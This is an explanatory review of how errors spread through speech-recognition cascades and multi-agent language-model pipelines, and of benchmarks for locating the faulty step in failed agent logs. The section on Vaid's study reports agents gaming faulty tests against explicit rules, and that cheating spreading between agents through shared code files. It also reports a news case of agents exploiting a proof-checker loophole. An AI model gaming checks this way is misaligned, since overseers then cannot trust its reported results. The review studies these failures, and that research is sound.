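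Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, also found an advantage for speech models. The systems converted spoken requests into instructions that a device could execute. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade of Whisper and a Qwen2.5 language model of the same size, and trained both on the same written examples. On a set of smart-home commands, the larger speech model got 99.3% exactly right in clean conditions and 65.8% at 0 decibels, compared with 98.3% and 60.2% for the cascade.

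All three studies took their noise from the same collection of recordings, and Billa used the same version of Whisper as Choi and colleagues. Yet at the same nominal noise level, the cascade lost 38 points on the smart-home commands and at most 4.2 in Billa's tests. The difference may lie in the tasks and voices. A news story read in a clear synthetic voice can lose many words before its topic becomes unrecognisable, but a command such as "Heat down" has only two. The two later studies also included newer speech models. There is still no general answer to which design copes better with noise, so an engineer would need to test both on recordings from the place where the system will run.

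### Dividing the errors with perfect transcripts

Choi and colleagues also gave the language models a perfect transcript, which makes it possible to estimate how much each component contributed to the failures. The table shows how often the larger systems identified the purpose of a request to a home assistant.

| Input | Cascade | Speech language model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect transcript | 91.2% | 91.6% |
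| Clean speech | 82.0% | 86.0% |
| Babble at 5 decibels | 50.7% | 59.5% |
| Babble at 0 decibels | 26.1% | 33.3% |

With clean speech, the cascade was wrong 18.0% of the time. It would have been wrong 8.8% of the time with perfect transcripts, so recognition errors added about 9.2 points, or about half of the total. At 0 decibels, it was wrong 73.9% of the time, and recognition errors added 65.1 points, or nearly nine tenths of the total. These are net figures, since a flawed transcript may occasionally lead to a right answer where the perfect one does not.

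The main source of error in the same chain can therefore differ between a quiet kitchen and a noisy one. On the smart-home commands, both systems were right every time when given a perfect transcript, so practically all the cascade's failures began with speech recognition. Billa's finding that most joint errors had a correct transcript applies to clear voices and news topics, not to cascades in general. An attribution study that reports one figure for each component should also state the conditions in which it was measured.

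The speech language model has no separate recogniser, but it also did worse with speech than with text. Its accuracy fell by 5.5 points with clean speech and by 58.3 points in heavy noise (0 decibels), while the cascade's fell by 9.2 and 65.1 points. On this task, removing the transcript reduced the loss of accuracy from speech by roughly 40% with clean speech and 10% in heavy noise. Choi and colleagues tested only one family of models with a single training run, so the exact percentages could change.

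Min, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a similar partial recovery for translation in *When End-to-End is Overkill*. On English recordings that they translated into Chinese, a text translation system scored 40.2 BLEU, a conventional cascade 36.8, and two end-to-end models 38.0 and 36.3. If the text score represents what was possible without recognition errors, the better end-to-end model recovered about a third of the cascade's loss, while the other did worse than the cascade.

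### The most accurate transcript may not translate best

A natural way to improve a cascade is to choose the recogniser with the lowest word error rate. Min and colleagues tested whether the transcript that looks best also leads to the best translation. For each recording, they translated the recogniser's five top-ranked transcripts and scored each translation against a human one.

The recogniser's first transcript gave the best translation in only 45.35% of cases, the second in 16.73%, and the fifth in 11.74%. Min and colleagues describe the 45.35% as cases where the best translation came from the transcript with the lowest word error rate, but their table sorts the transcripts by their position in the recogniser's list. The recogniser orders that list by how probable it estimates each transcript to be, and the most probable transcript is not always the most accurate. The result shows that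 the recogniser's first choice is often not the best one for translation, but it is weaker evidence that the most accurate transcript is often not the best one.

The figure may also exaggerate the problem. Two transcripts that differ in one minor word can have almost equally good translations, and because BLEU depends on exact wording, the translations of some lower-ranked transcripts probably scored higher by chance.

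There is still good reason to expect a recogniser's accuracy and usefulness to differ. Word error rate counts a harmless misspelt name, like those in Frau Meyer's call, the same as a wrong hour. Testing the recogniser alone can't show which errors matter, because that depends on what the next component does with them.

The recogniser also models language less well than the translation model. In one example it ranked "has put the rays on the top" above "has put the race on the top". In another it output "an immutable distributed lecture" instead of "ledger". The correct words were often further down its list of candidate transcripts. The top transcript contained 92.0% of the distinct words in the correct transcript, and the top five together contained 94.3%.

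Min and colleagues therefore gave all five transcripts to the translation model, aligned so that alternatives for the same word shared a position. After one round of training, this system scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 36.8 for the conventional cascade. The gain is small, but the method lets the translation model, which has more knowledge of language, choose between the alternatives.

Attribution is harder when the recogniser passes on more than one candidate word. Suppose the speaker says "race". In a conventional cascade, the recogniser is at fault if it passes on "rays". If it passes on both words and the translation model uses "rays", an engineer could fault the recogniser for ranking the wrong word first or the translation model for failing to use the right one. Testing each component on its own would not settle this, because neither test covers how the two components together choose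 the word.

### Readable transcripts and lost information

A cascade's transcript can make errors easy to locate. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a user said "Turn off the screen brightness", the recogniser wrote "turn off this room privately", and the language model switched off a privacy mode. Comparing the recording with the transcript reveals the recogniser's mistake. In another example, a user asked for rap music and the speech language model requested rock. Without a transcript, it is unclear whether the model misrecognised the word or recognised it and then wrote the wrong one. The cascade transcribed the same request correctly and got it right.

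In tests so far, end-to-end models have made limited use of tone of voice, even though the usual argument for giving up this record is that a transcript discards it. Billa found that the main cascade recognised emotions in television dialogue correctly 51.8% of the time, even though its language model received only the words. The three open speech models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51.9%. Ultravox retained information about pitch and loudness in its internal states, but erasing that information lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points.

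Sarcasm is a possible exception. Gemini identified it in 68.1% of clips and the main cascade in 60.0%. Gemini may have benefited from the tone of voice, or it may have a better language model. Billa suggests training models on pairs of recordings that have the same words but different tones, so that the models can't rely on the words alone.

When an end-to-end model also writes a transcript, the transcript explains a wrong translation only to the extent that the translation depends on it. In the 2019 experiment, correcting the attention-passing model's transcripts improved its translations far less than correcting the cascade's did, so a transcript error in such a model is weaker evidence of why a translation was wrong than a transcript error in a cascade.

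## Experiments on how errors spread among language-model agents

In a basic speech cascade, the translation model receives only the transcript. An agent usually also gets the original task, so it is more likely to detect an earlier agent's mistake, but it may also accept the mistake and build on it. Experiments have found both outcomes, and which is more common depends on the kind of error and on how the experimenters counted.

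### Chains that repair more errors than they add

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) reports the clearest counts of how often later agents correct earlier agents' errors. Barrak built chains of three agents to answer multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor answers after seeing the planner's proposal, and a critic sees both answers and gives the final one. Barrak filled these roles with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model in eight combinations. The questions came from AGIEval (a collection of exam questions), a set of logic problems and a set of programming problems.

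Every agent gives an answer and every question has a known solution, so a simple rule can record what each stage did:

- An agent repairs an answer if it receives a wrong one and gives the right one.
- An agent harms an answer if it receives the right one and gives a wrong one.
- If the final answer is wrong, the error began with the critic if the executor was right, with the executor if only the planner was right, and otherwise with the planner.

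| Model | Repaired as executor | Harmed as executor | Repaired as critic | Harmed as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Every model repaired more answers than it harmed, in both roles. Barrak describes these rates as totals over all the experiments, but they exactly match the AGIEval results expressed as shares of all the questions an agent handled. Converting the rates to counts shows that the planners got 377 of 2,104 answers wrong. The executors repaired 101 of those and harmed 11 others, which left 287 wrong. The critics repaired 78 and harmed 19, which left 228. In terms of the earlier repair formula, each later stage repaired about 27% of the wrong answers it received and harmed about 1% of the right ones.

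The table is a poor guide to which model corrects errors best, because some executors received more wrong answers than others. Claude's figure as executor was 10.01% and Gemini's was 1.27%, but one of Claude's three chains had GPT-4o as planner, and GPT-4o got 40.5% of the AGIEval questions wrong in that role. Gemini never followed GPT-4o as executor, so it had fewer errors to repair. If each planner erred equally often in all its chains, Claude repaired about half of the wrong answers it received and Gemini about one in seven. This comparison is still unfair to Gemini, because the questions a stronger planner got wrong were probably harder. A model's repair rate may therefore depend on which planner it follows.

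Barrak concludes that the planner has the most influence on whether a chain fails, and the rule traces about nine tenths of the failures on AGIEval to the planner. But the rule counts a failure as the planner's whenever all three agents got the question wrong, even if the executor rejected the planner's answer and chose a different wrong one. It also doesn't test whether the later agents would have kept a right answer, and they might not have on questions too hard for all three.

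The programming questions show how easily a chain can get credit for an improvement that has another cause. A chain of three Claude agents answered 97.6% of them correctly, compared with 53.5% for Claude alone. But Claude was already right 96.1% of the time as a planner, before any other agent had seen its answer. Nearly all the improvement therefore came before any checking, probably from different instructions or a stricter answer format.

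### An error score that can fall without corrections

Longer answers are harder to score because they mix true and false statements. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new answer.

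The researchers measured hallucination, meaning plausible statements that lack factual support. They split each answer into single claims and gave each claim a score h from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support. The score combines the claim's similarity to a list of verified facts with a language model's judgement. An answer with n claims then receives the average:

H = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)/n.

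In the three-agent chains, H fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Across all chains, each hand-over lowered a score for answer quality by about 0.017.

Because H is an average, it can fall even if no agent corrects anything. Suppose an answer has ten claims, six fully supported and four with no support, so that H is 0.4. If the next agent deletes two unsupported claims, H falls to 2/8, or 0.25. If it instead keeps all four unsupported claims and adds six well-known facts, H also falls to 0.25, or 4/16.

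Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35.2% of them, made 19.4% less wrong, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. Deletion therefore explains part of the fall in H, but correction probably explains more. These figures don't cover claims that a later agent added, so they can't rule out padding.

The choice of models also affected the result. In the main runs, each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. The last answer might therefore have scored better only because Llama 3 wrote it. A further test used all six orders, and when GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when it went first in the main runs. Access to earlier answers therefore probably explains a little over half of the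 fall from 0.422 to 0.272, and the choice of the last model probably explains most of the rest.

### Planted errors that spread through a team

Agents' own mistakes vary from run to run. To follow the same error repeatedly, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted single false claims in teams of agents. They model the spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t, then

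sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. Here β is the probability that one message carrying the claim persuades its reader, and δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim. The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers new adoption. If β is 0.5 and an agent reads two messages that both carry the claim, it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

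While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts growth if

βρ(A) > δ.

The matrix A records which agents read which others, and its spectral radius ρ(A) measures how strongly claims can multiply as they circulate. In a team of five agents that all read each other, ρ(A) is 4, so a claim grows unless δ is at least four times β.

This condition is of little use for a simple pipeline. In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition never holds. An error can still do damage without multiplying, as long as each agent passes it to the next. In the one-way chain of five agents that Xie and colleagues tested, a planted code word reached 92% of the agents on average.

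The code word had no meaning, so agents had no reason to reject it. In a more realistic test, the researchers put an outdated but plausible notice in one agent's instructions in each of six popular frameworks for building agent teams. In five frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but a reviewer with no independent source can't easily tell that a notice is out of date.

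In the two frameworks with a central agent, an error that began with that agent reached the whole team, while an error that began with another agent reached only 10% or 16% of it.

The way a false claim was presented also affected how often it spread. When Xie and colleagues inserted one as a plain message, it corrupted the final output in fewer than 12% of runs in nearly every combination of framework and task. When they made the claim look credible, it corrupted 77–100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. A test that plants only obvious mistakes would therefore overstate how well a team of agents corrects itself.

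Xie and colleagues then added software that records where each claim came from. The software splits messages into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradicted ones back to the agent that made them. Stricter settings also check uncertain claims against an outside knowledge base. On average, the final output stayed free of the planted error in 89–94% of runs, depending on the setting, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own work.

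A separate test removed parts of this defence. With no defence, 2% of outputs stayed clean. With recording and checking on but blocking off, 3% did. Tracing claims therefore did almost nothing to contain an error unless the software could also stop it. None of the tests removed the record alone, so they don't show how much it contributed to the full system. A record of where each claim came from is still useful to an investigator after a failure. Xie and colleagues suggest rebuilding it from old logs, though their main results measure how well the defence contains errors, not how often it identifies the right source.

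### What "17.2 times" means

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested how a team's structure affects its errors. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget.

| Structure | How the agents work | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Reported error amplification |
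|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately and a final step joins their results unchecked | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss each other's work | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

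Single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks, so the failure rate could not even double, and the figure of 17.2 cannot mean seventeen times as many failures. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit: if agents' errors are independent, and one surviving error is enough to spoil the result, n agents can raise the probability of failure at most n-fold. The teams in the main comparison had no more than four agents, so their limit would be fourfold.

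The last column estimates the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on the amount of text in the traces. The fourth column, calculated from average success rates, shows much smaller differences. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. After they controlled for other features of the teams, the amplification figure was no longer a significant predictor of success.

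Calling the result for independent teams "error propagation" is also misleading. Their agents never read each other's work, so one agent's error can reach the final output but can't cause another agent to err. The lower success rate more likely reflects the lack of checking and the smaller budget for each agent.

Structure mattered much more on particular tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%, probably because agents could research different parts of a question separately. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39–70% in relative terms. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and made the object in three turns. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could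 already see the inventory. This unnecessary work wasted the team's budget, and it didn't require an error to spread between agents.

### A fault that no agent shows alone

Testing GPT-4o as a planner would have revealed its high error rate before anyone put it in a chain. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes reward hacking, a fault that such tests can miss. A model that reward hacks passes a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly.

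Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents running the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, broke this rule 7% of the time when working alone.

Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that could read a file of their teammates' earlier code. Software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

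That comparison doesn't prove influence, because all agents may cheat more on some problems. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, raises a similar doubt about a real incident, in which agents that found others' exploits on a message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid addressed this by planting teammates' cheats in the file and varying only their number. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time with no accepted cheats in the file and 96% with one. With the same change, GPT-4.1's rate went from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

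Luna's starting rate of 44% is far above 7% because the instructions in this experiment said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while only 4 of 68 cheated in a team with an empty file and no such sentence.

Testing one agent with an empty file will give a cheating rate near 7%. The rate reaches 94% only when the agent receives an input that other agents create. If sixteen agents each cheat 7% of the time, independently, there is a 69% chance that at least one cheats in a given round. Once the software accepts that cheat, the other agents no longer face the conditions of the original test.

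Vaid's AI reviewer shows the same problem in a component that worked almost perfectly. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it would have done very well if tested alone. But the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it cheated. Deleting rejected code might prevent this, though Vaid has not tested it.

A tester could find the fault in a single agent by giving it a file that contains an accepted cheat, as Vaid in effect did. But it is hard to know in advance which of the many possible inputs from other agents to try. Running the whole team can reveal inputs that no tester thought of.

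In larger networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and removed the labels from all submissions. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends heavily on the task.

Agents can start cheating without researchers planting the first example. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one of a hundred agents working on mathematical proofs found a loophole in the software that checked the proofs. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

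Such cases are awkward for a method that must name one responsible step. Correcting the first cheat would usually have prevented the later ones, so it would count as the earliest decisive error. But every agent that copied it also broke an explicit rule. Correcting the faulty test, which no agent wrote, would have removed the reason to cheat.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | Source of the error | Who sees it | What the study counts |
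|---|---|---|---|
| Barrak | Agents' own wrong answers | The next one or two agents | Right and wrong answers at each stage |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Agents' own unsupported claims | All later agents | Average support per claim |
| Xie and colleagues | Planted false claims | Depends on the framework | Agents that adopt the claim, and corrupted final outputs |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | Agents' own errors | Depends on the structure | Completed tasks and extra work |
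| Vaid | Cheats, mostly planted | Agents that share a file | Agents that break the rule |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how well the agents could check an error independently. Barrak's critic agents had the original question and could work out the answer themselves. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the agents that received an outdated notice had little to compare it with. Vaid's agents had a rule against cheating, but also a record suggesting that the system tolerated it.

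Agents' own errors include slips that a second attempt easily corrects, whereas experimenters can choose planted errors for their plausibility. Experiments with natural errors show how often a chain fails in ordinary use. Planting errors shows what happens after a convincing one gets in, so an engineer would need to know how common convincing errors are before using those results to predict the ordinary failure rate.

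The share of agents that adopt an error also doesn't determine whether the final output is wrong. If the first four of five agents adopt a false claim but the last one rejects it, 80% of the team has the error and the final output is still right. If only the last agent adopts it, the output is wrong even though just 20% of the team has the error.

Whether a chain amplifies errors depends on what it is compared with. The chain with GPT-4o as planner, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic answered 9.1% of the AGIEval questions wrong. That is less than a quarter of GPT-4o's 40.5% error rate as planner, but about a fifth higher than the 7.6% error rate of Gemini, the chain's best model, when it answered alone.

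## Annotated failure logs: can people or models find the faulty step?

When a team of agents fails in ordinary use, an engineer has to find the error by reading the log, whereas experimenters who plant an error in a chain already know where it is. To test how well people and language models can find the faulty step, researchers use logs of failed runs in which experts have labelled it.

### The first labelled collection

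Zhang and colleagues published the first collection of this kind, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed attempts by 127 systems to answer questions that require work such as searching the web. An algorithm called CaptainAgent built 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrator and specialised agents for jobs such as browsing and opening files. These logs have 5 to 130 steps.

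Three experts on AI agents divided the logs among themselves. For each log, one expert first named one agent and one step as at fault, gave a reason, and marked the label as uncertain if in any doubt. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and checked samples of each other's work for consistency. Labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. It was difficult largely because the annotators had to check what the agents had seen. For example, if an agent failed to find a fact on a website, the annotator had to visit the site to see whether the fact was there.

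Depending on the annotator, 15–30% of the labels were uncertain. The guidelines also required an answer in every case, so an annotator who saw no obvious mistake still had to choose an agent. The labels don't show whether the chosen agent made a plain error or was only the most plausible of several weak candidates.

### Three ways to question a model

Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, mostly with GPT-4o:

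- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the log one step at a time and judges whether the latest step contains an error that could hinder the task. The first step that it judges to be wrong is its answer.
- **Halving.** The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

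They ran each method with and without the correct answer to the original question. The table averages the two.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

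The paper's headline results, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, are averages over short and long logs and come from different methods. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent, but it found the right step only 8.7% of the time, worse than the 11.6% expected from guessing. Going through the log step by step worked best for identifying the step, but the model stops at the first suspicious step without seeing whether a later agent repaired the error.

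Combining the two methods worked somewhat better. When the model first named an agent from the whole log and then examined only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12.3% of the long logs, but it processed nearly nine times as much text as when it read the log once. On the longest logs, with more than about 90 steps, all three basic methods had close to zero accuracy.

### Miscounted steps

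A good part of this poor performance came from miscounting steps. When Ma and colleagues repeated the all-at-once test, GPT-4o named a step beyond the end of the log in 14% of the long logs and 21% of the short ones. The logs did not number their steps, so the model had to count them itself.

Numbering the steps raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 15% to 40% on short logs and from 6% to 21% on long ones. Adding the annotators' guidelines to the prompt raised it to 24% on long logs but lowered it to 35% on short ones. Agent accuracy changed by only a few points, as expected, since a model can name an agent without counting steps. GPT-4o was therefore much better than random guessing at finding the faulty step, although the original scores suggested otherwise.

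The way a log divides a run into steps can also lower a model's score. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* notes that Who&When spreads Magentic-One's choice of the next agent over several steps, so a model can identify the right decision and still give the wrong step number. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the label, the all-at-once method scored 43% on the long logs. But that allowance also makes guessing easier, because in a log of 50 steps it usually accepts eleven of them.

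### Current models

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, from October 2026, tested recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of Who&When.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
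| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

These models name the right step in about half of the short logs and about a third of the long ones. The seven much smaller models tested on the same task found the right step in 0–11% of the long logs, so the paper's results don't support its description of the larger models' lead there as modest.

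Judging from the percentages, the test used only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, because every score is a whole number of 63rds or 28ths. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra's 52.4% on short logs is 33 out of 63, and Claude Opus 4.8's 39.3% on long logs is 11 out of 28. Since 63 is half of the 126 short logs, the researchers probably set the other half aside to train the classifiers described below.

With so few logs, luck has a large effect on the scores. If a model is right on a share p of n logs, a common estimate of the range of true rates compatible with that result (the Wilson interval) is

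[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 11 right out of 28, this gives 0.406 ± 0.170, or about 24% to 58%. The lowest score on the long logs, 7 out of 28, gives about 13% to 43%. The ranges overlap so much that the order of the five models on long logs could easily be due to chance. For the best short-log score, the range is 40% to 64%.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement since 2025 comes from better models. Once Ma and colleagues numbered the steps, GPT-4o scored 40% on short logs and up to 24% on long ones, close to the weakest scores in the table. The comparison is rough, because Ma and colleagues used all the short logs and supplied the correct answer to the task. The newer models may also have had a less suitable prompt. They probably worked step by step, because the small models' scores in the same comparison are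 identical to their step-by-step scores elsewhere in the paper.

The agent scores on long logs, up to 82%, are less impressive than they seem. All these logs come from Magentic-One, and Zhang and colleagues most often labeled its web-browsing agent as the one at fault. A model can therefore score well by usually naming that agent. Gemma 4B, one of the small models, named the right agent in 17 of the 28 long logs but the right step in only 2.

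### Information that small models do not state

The October study also tested whether models hold more information about the faulty step than their answers reveal. It used probes like those Gorbett and colleagues trained to judge claims. The researchers took the model's internal state at the end of each step in a log and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the steps labelled as faulty from the others. On new logs, they took the highest-scoring step as the answer.

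In seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the probes found the right step in 37–48% of the short logs, while the best of three prompts found it in 11–24%. On long logs, the probes scored 18–29% and the best prompts 4–18%. The paper calls this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

That name is probably an overstatement. The researchers trained the probes on labelled logs, whereas the prompted models had no labelled examples to learn from. A probe can therefore learn what the annotators tended to pick, which isn't information the model already held. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also trains on labelled logs but uses no language model. The method counts words, word pairs and short strings of letters in each step, and learns which of these distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same run. On the 126 short Who&When logs, it ranked the labelled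 step first 37% of the time, about as often as the weakest probes. Much of the probes' advantage may therefore come from training on the labels.

Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment in the October study, which changed the models' own answers. The researchers used training logs to find attention heads (the parts of a model that control which earlier text it draws on) that focused on the faulty step. For each new log, they picked a step by a vote based on where these heads focused, then added a signal for that step to the heads that most influenced the model's answer. This intervention, called grafting, improved on the best prompt for all seven models. Step accuracy rose to 22–38% on short logs and 11–29% on long ones. Choosing the heads also depended on labelled examples, but each head's focus on a step came from the model's original training.

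*ReCast* trains a network on internal states to find the faulty step, and it beat the strongest competing method by 5.7 percentage points on Who&When's short logs and 9.2 on its long ones. It also measured how similar the internal state at the faulty step was to the states at other steps, and found little separation between them. This is compatible with both its own result and the earlier ones, because a faulty step can resemble its neighbours in most respects and still differ in a few that a trained classifier can pick out.

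### Checking the labels

All these scores assume that the annotators found the right step. Ma and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, reviewed the labels of 29 long logs and judged 14 of them uncertain. Some had more than one problem:

- In nine logs, the team made several attempts at the task, and each attempt could have its own decisive error.
- In five, the fault lay between two agents, such as an unclear instruction that another agent carried out badly.
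- In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

In one run, the team had to identify the oldest of a set of flavours and then examine a photograph. Step 24 is labelled as the faulty step, but the reviewers found no obvious error there. They noted that if the fault was the browsing agent's failure to recognise clickable tabs, steps 12, 16 and 20 were equally good candidates. The team later found the correct flavour and had almost solved the task when it reached its round limit at step 129.

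The models' scores depended heavily on how certain the reviewers were of the labels. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels that the reviewers considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones. GPT-4o matched 44% and 24%, respectively.

This is good evidence that doubtful labels lower the scores, but the size of the effect is unclear. Five of the 15 certain labels point to a step where a content filter blocked the model and the log recorded an error. Such a failure is easy to label and to find, so some of the gap may reflect simpler faults rather than better labels. Ma and colleagues also say they came to suspect the labels by comparing them with the models' answers. If they made this comparison before the review, it may have drawn their attention to labels that the models' answers didn't match.

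### Experts who label independently

MP-Bench, a collection by In and colleagues, was built to measure disagreement directly. They hired three experts with at least five years' experience in AI, and each labelled all 289 logs without discussing them. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked. They explained each choice and described what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours.

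All three experts marked 16% of the steps that anyone marked, two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. Pairs of experts disagreed on up to about 60% of cases.

Experts can agree on the main cause of a failure even when they disagree about other steps, so that figure does not mean that they disagree about the main cause of 60% of failures. Suppose two experts both mark step 4 as a serious error, and one also marks steps 7 and 9 as lesser ones. They disagree on two of the three marked steps but may agree completely on the most important one. MP-Bench counts all of this disagreement, which a test that requires a single answer would hide.

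In and colleagues rank the steps in each log by how many experts marked them, and have each model produce its own ranking from three separate answers. They compare the rankings with a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain. In its simpler form, the model earns

Σ g(i)/log₂(i + 1),

where g(i) is the number of experts who marked the step that the model ranked in place i. Dividing this by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

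Suppose all three experts marked step 4 and one of them also marked step 7. A model that ranks step 7 first and step 4 second gets 1/1 + 3/1.585, or 2.89. The best possible total is 3/1 + 1/1.585, or 3.63, so the model scores 0.80 even though it put the less important step first.

By this measure, applied to the top five places in the ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on long logs and 0.80 on short ones, while random rankings scored 0.24 and 0.42. In et al. conclude that models can attribute failures, and that earlier results looked poor because the evaluations allowed only one correct answer.

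The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, since the models clearly beat random rankings. The second half is weaker, because a score of 0.80 under these rules can't be compared with 14% under the old ones, and the earlier results came from older models that had to count unnumbered steps. Numbering the steps alone lifted GPT-4o well above chance when scored against single labels. Strict scoring does mark defensible answers as wrong, but it was not the only reason for the low scores.

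*Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports better agreement in its own collection, TraceElephant, which has 220 failed runs. It uses Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D₀/Dₑ,

where D₀ is how much the annotators disagreed and Dₑ is how much they would have disagreed by chance. Before discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. These are not percentages of agreement. But if random labels would differ 95% of the time, and the measure treats all wrong steps alike, an alpha of 0.64 means that two annotators chose different steps about 34% of the time.

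The higher agreement may have come from a fuller record and from stricter rules, such as blaming a verifier that misses an error it was supposed to catch. It's unclear how much data the agreement figures are based on, because the paper also describes dividing the logs evenly among the annotators, and agreement can only be measured on logs that more than one person labelled.

### Logs that leave out what agents received

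Some failures are hard to trace because the log is incomplete. Who&When records what each agent produced but not the full input it received. If a research agent finds the right figure and a writing agent then reports the wrong one, you can't tell from the log whether the right figure reached the writing agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably traced from outputs alone.

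TraceElephant therefore records each agent's inputs, instructions and tools, as well as the system's design. The table shows how well GPT-4o did with different parts of this record. The model could look up individual steps as needed and was given the correct answer to the task.

| Record available | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the task and system description | 57% | 23% |
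| Without the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The full record raised step accuracy by about three quarters. The inputs contributed more than the system description, which suggests that the model, like a human investigator, needs to see an agent's inputs to judge whether the agent made a mistake.

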